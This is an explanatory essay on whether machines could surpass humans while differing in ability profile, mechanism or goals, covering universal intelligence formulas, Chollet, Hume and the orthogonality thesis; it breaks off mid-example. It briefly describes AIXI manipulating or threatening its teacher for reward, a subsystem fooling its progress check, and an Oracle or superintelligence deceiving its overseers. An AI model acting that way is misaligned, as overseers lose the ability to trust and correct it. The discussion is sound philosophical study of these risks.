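# Whether machine intelligence can exceed human intelligence while differing in kind

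## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do with their minds, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation or planning a journey. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked what would happen if machines became better at these things than their makers. Such a machine might be much like a very quick and well-read person, or it might be stranger. The stranger possibility has led both philosophers and engineers to ask whether something could be better than people at achieving its goals and have goals that people do not share.

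The question contains three claims. The first is that machines can exceed people, meaning they can do better at tasks both attempt. The second is that machines can think differently, meaning they can reach their answers by a different process. The third is that machines can want different things. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

A bonobo wants some things that few people care for, such as a fresh nest of branches in a tree each night, but it does not outdo people at planning or engineering. The chess programs of the 1960s worked differently from people, searching through far more positions before each move, but good club players still beat them. Their only aim in the game was the same as their opponents'. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at long division and wants nothing, but it also works unlike a brain. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a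 cleaner example of exceeding without any other difference. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. The prisoner has a human mind and a human wish to be free, and exceeds the masters through speed alone.

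People easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another. Winning every game of chess, for example, shows nothing about a program's goals. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the usual argument that very intelligent machines would be dangerous needs a separate assumption, that such intelligence does not bring benevolence. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have argued that it does.

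### Degree and kind

People have long argued about whether humans differ "in kind" from other animals. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin (1871) described the mental gap between humans and the highest animals as immense, but still "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Faculties that people boast of, such as memory, curiosity, imitation and reason, appear in other animals in an early and sometimes a well-developed form. Darwin suggested that powers that seemed unique to humans, such as abstraction, might be by-products of other highly developed faculties, and that these owed most to the long use of language. A difference of degree can therefore be of any size, provided that both minds have the same faculties and one has them to a greater degree.

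Darwin also imagined an ape assessing itself. The ape admits that it can plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but has never thought of shaping a stone into a tool and is even less capable of mathematics. It would risk its life for others in its troop, but it cannot comprehend a disinterested love of all living creatures. The ape thus differs from humans in both ability (tool-making and mathematics) and motive (love of all creatures). Darwin bases his case for continuity on a third category, the underlying mental faculties.

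Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) took the other side in *Darwin's mistake*, arguing that the biological continuity between humans and other animals hides a deep mental discontinuity. They said humans come much closer than other animals to working as a physical symbol system, a term from computer science for a device that combines symbols by rules and so can reason about relations between relations. But in their abstract they describe a "discontinuity in the degree to which" humans and animals manage this, so the two camps could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to call the difference one of kind.

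We can call a difference one of kind if more of the same ability would not remove it. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. If not, the gap between dogs and people is one of kind by this definition, whatever ancestors they share. Vinge offers no evidence, but he makes clear that the evidence would be whether the gap closes when the lesser mind gets more speed, time or memory.

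One mind can differ in kind from another in its ability profile, its mechanism or its motives. An ability profile is the pattern of tasks a mind does well and badly. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people look like all-rounders only by human standards. Evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, so walking is easy for them and hard for computers, while chess is easier for computers. The researchers call Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, good at chess only compared with other humans. More practice would not bring him level with the best programs.

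Mechanism is the process that produces the performance. An abacus and an electronic calculator give the same sums by different means, so two systems with the same profile may have different mechanisms. Motives are the aims that the performance serves. A pharmacist and a poisoner may know the same chemistry, and learning more of it would not give either one the other's motives.

### Capability, goals and values

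Capability, or ability, is how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks and environments. This wording follows a 2007 definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Goldfeder and colleagues object that Legg and Hutter's range includes every environment a computer could simulate, and that no system with finite resources could do well in all of them. The objection is fair against the full definition, but the claim that machines can exceed people needs only a comparison over a stated list of tasks, and the objection doesn't apply to that. For a calculator, the list would contain only arithmetic.

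In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Neither definition requires the ends to be good.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. The same behaviour can serve either kind of goal, so watching what an agent does will not always reveal its final goals. For example, most people value their survival for its own sake, but a machine might protect itself only because it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off.

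An agent's values are its final goals and the standing preferences that guide its choices. To "want" something, in this sense, is to have values that favour it, and implies no feeling. Bostrom says an agent may count as having motives only if they are part of how it makes decisions. A calculator has no motives by this test, since nothing in it chooses between outcomes. The best-known claim about how capability and values relate is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

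### Language models

Much of the recent evidence about machines comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network text and calculates a penalty for each prediction, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The program then slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text.

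The result is a network that can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers next fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. They also give it tasks and adjust the weights to favour whatever led to answers that a human judge or an automatic check scored well. If they connect its output to other software, it can act as an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which such agents moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Nobody writes the model's methods or goals into the weights by hand. Training shapes both indirectly, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a model can do, how it does it and what it tends to pursue.

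### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good treated ability and motive as separate matters early on. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Three years later, Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

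Later writers took up the idea in the form Good (1965) gave it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had to add this proviso, which Vinge quotes, because the definition does not include docility.

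Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rest on vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that people would probably build it in their own image. He declined to guess the principles of later machines, which ultraintelligent designers would create. He was right to favor neural circuitry, but he also thought the first machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century, and it did not.

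Good's definition ranks minds, with one level above the cleverest human, whereas the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed something more like a map. His 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", as summarised in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), urged researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without, and to chart how behaving systems resemble and differ from one another. This work involves describing what different minds can do and explaining those abilities through the properties of virtual machines, meaning machines that consist of running software. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman later added the niches that different minds occupy, meaning the sets of requirements each mind has to meet. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) includes extraterrestrial minds, artificial minds, and minds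 that evolution could have produced but never did.

Sloman expected the map to show many discontinuities. That complicates the dispute over Darwin, because there might be several breaks between an ape and a person, some of them small. The question of whether the two differ in degree or in kind would then have no single answer.

Later writers used the map to argue that humans fill very little of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the site Read the Sequences, draws all of humanity as a tiny dot. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, had nearly identical brains and would be close neighbours in the space of minds. This is a useful reminder not to treat human minds as the pattern for all others, but a map of possible minds doesn't show how likely anyone is to build them. The number of possible minds doesn't help either. Yampolskiy proves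 that there are infinitely many by repeatedly copying a mind and changing its favourite number from N to N+1, but the resulting minds don't differ in any way that matters.

"Superintelligence" owes its present meaning to Bostrom (1998), whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* applied it to an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and because nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book uses the word for any mind that far outdoes "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted in 2025). *AI as IA* (2025) observes that the usual explanation starts from human general intelligence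 and adds more of it. Neither of Bostrom's definitions specifies what a superintelligence is made of or whether it is conscious. They require only that a system exceed human intelligence, which it could do with human methods and values or with neither.

Others set the threshold differently. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, picture a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the US legislators Sanders and Casar, a system qualifies if it matches people across a broad range of tasks or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Even the second test concerns ability, so a system could meet it without wishing to disempower anyone.

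### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual and formal arguments can show that a combination, such as great capability with a very odd final goal, involves no contradiction. They cannot show that anyone will build such a thing, or how hard it would be to avoid building it. Experiments that give apes and people the same tasks provide a real case of one kind of mind outperforming another. They can reveal where the human lead is large and where it is small or missing, and some also bear on motives. They settle nothing directly about machines, which share neither a body nor an ancestry with apes or people. People use arguments by analogy to extend the comparison to machines. These arguments can make a mind above the human level easier to believe in, but they are only as strong as the similarity between the two cases.

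A test can show conclusively that an AI system outperformed people on the tested tasks on the day of the test. The system's pattern of errors, or measurements of the activity inside its network, can support a claim about how it thinks. Ability scores don't reveal its goals, because two systems with the same ability can have different goals.

To learn about wants, researchers can train a model so that its values change and then measure whether its ability has changed too. A clear change in values without a change in ability would show that the two can vary separately in that model under that training, but they might still be linked in a far more capable mind. A change in behaviour after training also does not establish that the model's final goals have changed, since the new behaviour might instead serve the goals it already had.

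## Whether different kinds of intelligence can be ranked

Two minds are easy to compare on a single task, but harder to compare when they are good at different things. If one is better at comforting people and the other at checking proofs, anyone who calls either "more intelligent" has to decide how much each task counts.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt to settle this is mathematical. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number. They picture an agent and its environment taking turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct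 guess. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here μ is one environment, such as the coin game, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

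The weights have to differ because equal weight can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their score to reward agents that make the simpler guess, and weighting environments by simplicity does this on average.

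Legg and Hutter's formula produces some odd rankings. It gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would rank. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is set up to handle input from human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Nobody can calculate a human's exact score, since no program can find K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment.

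It's also unclear why ability in simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and a surgeon's skill is no less impressive because operating theatres are complicated to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

### How the weights decide the winner

A small example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights given to different tasks. Suppose a human and a machine each try three tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The human scores 0.9 at calming a frightened child, 0.5 at checking a proof and 0.6 at translating a contract. The machine scores 0.4, 0.95 and 0.8. If calming the child has a weight of 0.6 and the other tasks have 0.2 each, the human leads by 0.76 to 0.59. If calming the child has a weight of 0.2 and the others have 0.4 each, the machine leads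 by 0.78 to 0.62, even though the task scores are the same. When the other two tasks count equally, the human wins if the weight for calming the child is above about 0.39 and loses if it is below.

Legg and Hutter hoped that basing weights on program length would avoid choosing them by hand, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Switching from one to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. That difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of something very long, but it can change weights greatly, because seven extra bits divide a weight by 128. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that a different reference machine can change the relative intelligence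 of two agents, though Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking of agents as much as anyone likes. They began with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They described an environment that never gives a reward after AIXI's first action and always gives the full reward after any other, and showed that some other reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. On that machine, the same agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. By a similar method, they could bring any computable agent close to the top of the ranking, including one that does nothing.

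These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Leike and Hutter considered requiring the chosen machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The score is still useful for comparing agents once people have agreed on a machine. However, it doesn't give a ranking that is independent of what people care about, which was the original reason for wanting a formula.

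### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no better formula will be found. They criticize what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow skill through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They argue that if someone listed every type of task, weighted each one and calculated a system's intelligence as, say, 3.56, there would always be another model that was about as plausible and gave a very different result. They also doubt that such models measure any one thing. Working out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take a great deal of intelligence, but that is no reason to think that they draw on a common ability.

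The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, had made a similar case with animals. If intelligence had one dimension, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by it, but they have no such ranking. Squirrels can remember where they left thousands of acorns, which people cannot do, but are less capable than us in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that we should instead think of AI as alien.

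Psychologists have something like a single scale for human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can extract a common factor, known as *g*, from the scores. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends *g* but denies that we can learn anything about machines from it. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but this doesn't explain how engines work, and imagining a car with an enormous rating doesn't help anyone build one. Pinker adds that simple programs have outdone people on parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s.

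Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to ask how much a mind resembles ours. They place intelligences on a scale from familiar to strange, according to how much they think like us. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar, doing intellectual tasks as we do, but inwardly strange because its underlying processes are different. They expect AI to be strange both outwardly and inwardly, with superhuman ability in some areas, poor performance in others, and errors that hardly any person would make. They also say that AI's goals are unlike ours because its makers impose them. But that might equally make the goals more like human ones, and their argument about uneven ability doesn't support the claim either.

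*From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) calls the language models of that period savant systems. They could write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but they made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed. Schneider contrasts them with "strict AGI", artificial general intelligence that behaves exactly as a normal human would on cognitive tasks. To become strict AGI, a savant system would have to lose some of its abilities as well as its faults, and nobody has a reason to build that. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning that superintelligence is close might therefore wait too long.

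If intelligence is uneven, we can infer much less from a single result about a machine than about a person. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no change, yet an image-recognition program gets it badly wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that these programs respond consistently to image features that people can't see. The errors are real, but they are blind spots rather than proof, as critics have claimed, that the program understands nothing. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

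A high IQ score may be a fair sign of a person's other abilities, because the two go together in humans. They may not go together in a language model, so its score is evidence only of how well it solves puzzles like those in the test.

These arguments are persuasive about overall rankings. But calling an AI "strange" or "alien" doesn't explain much by itself, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that talk of alien intelligence avoids most of the philosophical questions about how these systems work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also points out that we can compare even a radically non-human AI with people on one dimension at a time, such as planning or scientific ability.

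### Skill and the ability to learn

Before comparing minds task by task, we need to decide whether to compare what they can do now or what they can learn. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI researchers have confused the two. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things. A chess program, by contrast, may have got its skill from its programmers or from a vast number of examples. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good action for each situation in a dense sample from a video game, and returns the action for the nearest match. With enough data the table could beat anyone, though it has almost no ability to deal with anything new.

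Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they weren't prepared for, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. By this definition, Deep Blue exceeded Kasparov at chess without being more intelligent than him. Legg and Hutter had earlier made a similar point, writing that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

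Chollet doesn't offer this as a universal scale. He calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective", and human skill can be uneven even within one kind of problem. People are good at finding a short route through points on a map, for example, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He recommends measuring machines against human tasks because those are the tasks we understand. He also sees no reason to think that human learning is as efficient as possible.

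Critics have questioned whether efficiency is all there is to intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficiency as one sign of intelligence and doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. Chollet tests for efficiency with ARC, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people but not solvable by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that success on ARC might show only an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. By contrast, it finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

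Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further than Chollet and propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns, because the list of possible skills is endless and can't be tested one by one.

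If intelligence is judged by the ability to learn, a machine that cooks badly today could count as exceeding us at cooking, provided a week of training would put it ahead of every chef. Leading on every existing test would not be enough if the machine couldn't learn a new job. The machine also needn't have all its skills at once. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, so a system might be able to learn to beat people at any given task without ever beating them at every task at the same time.

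The proposal doesn't settle how to measure speed or which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome machines that improve by playing against themselves in simulation. Such a machine might master a game overnight after playing more games than a person could in many lifetimes. That is fast when measured in hours but very slow when measured in examples, which is closer to Chollet's measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined and say that their argument doesn't depend on it, but a ranking would. One system might learn languages faster and another carpentry, and somebody would again have to decide how much weight to give each.

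### Exceeding people without a single scale

Sometimes one mind can be ranked above another without choosing specific weights for the tasks. Suppose that developers improve the machine in the earlier example until it scores 0.92 with the child, 0.97 on the proof and 0.85 on the contract. Its lead over the human is now 0.02 times the child's weight, plus 0.47 times the proof's, plus 0.25 times the contract's. This sum is positive for any positive weights, so the machine always ranks higher. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Models X and Y could still give different sizes for a dominant machine's lead, but both would have to rank it first.

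One agent can dominate another only over a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all the environments a computer could simulate. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions differ, rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because hardly anyone cares about such environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with AIXI, an agent with no built-in knowledge of the Earth. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though it would outperform Google's self-driving software in environments that have nothing to do with roads.

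Often a contest determines which tasks belong on the list. If a law firm needs someone to check proofs and translate contracts, even the earlier machine dominates the human, scoring 0.95 to 0.5 on proofs and 0.8 to 0.6 on translation. The human's skill with children is irrelevant to that job. Similarly, squirrels' better memory for acorns gives them no control over whether people cut down the forest. To show that a machine could beat people in an important struggle, we would only need to show that it was better at the tasks that decided the outcome.

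Kelly's conclusion is therefore too strong. Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which would be an empty prediction if "smarter than humans" were meaningless in every sense. Kelly's main reason is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't match specialised ones. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably lose to a specialist at each. They may well be right, but a machine could be worse than some other machine at every task and still do all of them better than people can.

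Pinker also objects to the forecast. He says anyone can describe Superman, but flight, X-ray vision and great strength don't come from one underlying power, and we should expect a separate machine for each. Aaronson replies that people can think of their devices as mere tools because there are still so many things only people can do, and asks what happens when devices "can do everything important that we can do, much better". A nineteenth-century sceptic could have doubted that one machine would play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, as computers now do. Aaronson's other reply works whether or not intelligence is a single thing. He sees no physical reason why human brains should be near the limit, since the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size.

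Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful than Kelly. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI, and they mention that AI systems still struggle with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. Flight gives their view some support, since airliners use a different method from birds and fly far faster but cannot land on a twig.

A difference in architecture gives us reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but a machine can have a very different pattern from ours and still be ahead everywhere. The improved machine in the example is barely better than the human with the child and almost twice as good at the proof. Schneider allows that a savant system could become superintelligent without ever being humanlike. Human advantages have also tended not to last. People once thought that chess needed the full range of human thought,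 and machines have become good at the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to favour people.

People will almost certainly keep some advantage over machines if the list of tasks is long enough, since it could include recognising pictures altered to fool machines. These advantages matter only if they give people some control over the outcome. Recognising altered pictures probably wouldn't, but manual dexterity might, because a machine that can't repair its own hardware depends on someone who can.

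## The argument that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

A machine that surpassed people at every important task might still have the same goals as people. Many philosophers have thought that its goals would at least have to be good, because anyone who reasons well can learn from reason what to aim for. The best-known argument against this view is nearly three centuries old.

### Hume on reason and desire

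In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reason could only work out how ideas relate, as in mathematics, and discover causes and effects from experience. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he didn't care about the debt or anything else the money could do, the total would not move him to act.

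Hume concluded that reason can't oppose a desire, since only a contrary impulse can. He called reason the "slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions. He also argued that a desire can't be true or false, because it isn't a copy of anything. Anger no more refers to another object than thirst or being more than five feet tall does. He therefore thought that someone could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

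Hume did allow that reasoning can change what people want when a desire rests on a mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to be delicious will stop longing for it on learning that it isn't. Someone who is taking steps towards an end will lose interest in those steps on finding that they don't work. We should therefore expect a more intelligent agent to revise its instrumental goals often. Hume's claim is that reasoning does not supply the final ones.

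Hume also explained why people think reason can motivate them. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are often so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. If he was right, a wise and kind person's kindness doesn't come from their wisdom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes the merchant argument as largely empirical. The argument relies on how human minds seem to work, so it can't show that every possible mind works the same way. But a claim about what machines could be like requires much less than Hume's theory, only that some possible minds reason very well and have strange aims.

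### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles to it (hence "orthogonal"). More or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent. One is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another, now the stock example, wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

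The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect its goals to its decisions. And a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The argument depends partly on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, which an agent can meet without having sensible goals. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays. Somebody could reject the thesis by defining "intelligence" to include caring about the right things,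 but that wouldn't make a machine that was good at achieving its goals any less powerful.

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe, say, that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief would make it less cruel. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone don't motivate action. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The belief might provide some motive but be overridden by a stronger desire. An agent might also be superb at planning without acquiring beliefs that motivate it. Or engineers might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, and aim it at any outcome they chose. This last suggestion, unlike the other two, comes close to assuming what Bostrom wants to show.

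### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong argues for it at greater length, drawing on computer science and avoiding the question of whether there are moral truths. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, starting with ideal agents and moving in steps towards ones that people might build.

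**Ideal agents.** Armstrong begins with AIXI, the theoretical agent that Leike and Hutter used in their proof about reference machines. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), introduced the model, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that fits on one line. To choose each action, AIXI considers every course of action open to it, including how it would respond to anything it might see later. In simplified form, it scores each course by

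Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r_k + … + r_m), summed over every program q that fits its experience so far.

Here k is the current step and m is the last step of AIXI's lifetime. The sum r_k + … + r_m is the reward that the course of action would earn from now on if q described the world correctly. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and shorter programs get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's score. AIXI takes the first action of the best course, observes the result, discards every program that predicted something else, and repeats.

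AIXI's formula doesn't specify what the reward is for. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent gets +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. If engineers swapped the signs, the same formula would produce an agent that learned to lose. Armstrong argues that people can turn any goal they can measure into a reward like this.

However, AIXI isn't perfectly neutral between goals. It has to learn what earns the reward, and Genewein and colleagues point out that it initially treats simple reward rules as exponentially more likely than complicated ones. It would therefore tend to need more experience to work out a complicated goal.

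It's also doubtful that AIXI would want paperclips just because it was rewarded for making them. It might want only the reward. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the things AIXI might do to get more reward. If AIXI wants only the reward, it has the same final goal however the engineers set up the reward, so it is a poor example of an agent that can have any goal.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly fix this. They replace the reward with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. They prove that a best strategy exists whenever the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future barely affect the number. But the function still scores what the agent observes, so paperclips count only if they show up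 in its observations.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a goal that no agent could pursue perfectly. The agent can collect a reward once, and the reward is 1 − 1/t at step t, so collecting at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99. The agent has to collect at some point to get anything, but it would always get more by waiting one more step. This is only a minor problem for the thesis, since an agent that waited until step 1,000 would get 0.999.

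No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation never finishes. Hutter reports that a practical approximation learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple kind of poker without anyone giving it the rules. One program can therefore serve several goals, though these are only games. To cover highly intelligent agents, Armstrong imagines something like AIXI designing the best agent for its goal that could exist in our world. If the design would work, such an agent is physically possible, even though the AIXI-like designer isn't.

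Anyone who denies that any level of intelligence can serve any goal has to name a goal for which every design would fail, even if a whole society worked on the problem for a million years. Armstrong adds that a rich society with a strong enough motive could pursue the goal itself. His point is persuasive about ability, because a country that earned a fortune for each paperclip would surely get very good at making them. But the country would want the fortune, and paperclips would only be an instrumental goal.

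Armstrong argues that if people can build AI as capable as an average person, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Some designs have a separate component for the goal, so engineers could change the goal directly. Neural networks generally don't, so he suggests other methods for them. An AI copied from a human brain could have any goal that a person has had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists.

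To go beyond human goals, Armstrong starts with a person held at gunpoint, who may work hard at almost anything the gunman demands without becoming any less intelligent. Engineers could build a system that works the same way, with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. The system as a whole would then pursue that goal. The punished part would still want only to avoid punishment, though, and might look for ways to fool the part that measures progress.

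Armstrong admits that the thesis looks most vulnerable when it is applied to superintelligences that people could build, because these might all end up with one of a few goals. He replies that the builders would have their own goals and would do all they could to prevent this. Immoral builders, for example, would try to make a machine that didn't care about morality. He grants that this reply is less effective against the milder suggestion that some large groups of goals are out of reach.

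His better argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. The AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal.

The argument depends most on this last step, because the earlier ones are about agents that nobody could build or that are no more capable than people. The step works only if a system's predictive ability can be put to any use. That seems likely, since every planner has to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if this skill worked for only a few goals. But an Oracle also has to decide which facts are worth working out, and training it to do that well might give it aims of its own. It could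 then answer questions in whatever way served those aims. Armstrong sees a similar weakness in a related proposal, where a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, because it fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. He says that his arguments don't "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, but do make it more likely, which seems about right.

### One planner with two goals

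A small example shows how the same intelligence can serve different goals. Suppose there are four plans for using a piece of land. A weak planner finds two of them and a strong planner finds all four.

| Plan | Paperclips | Trees saved | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 10 | 2 | Both planners |
| Machine | 30 | 1 | Both planners |
| Nature reserve | 5 | 40 | Strong planner only |
| Factory | 60 | 0 | Strong planner only |

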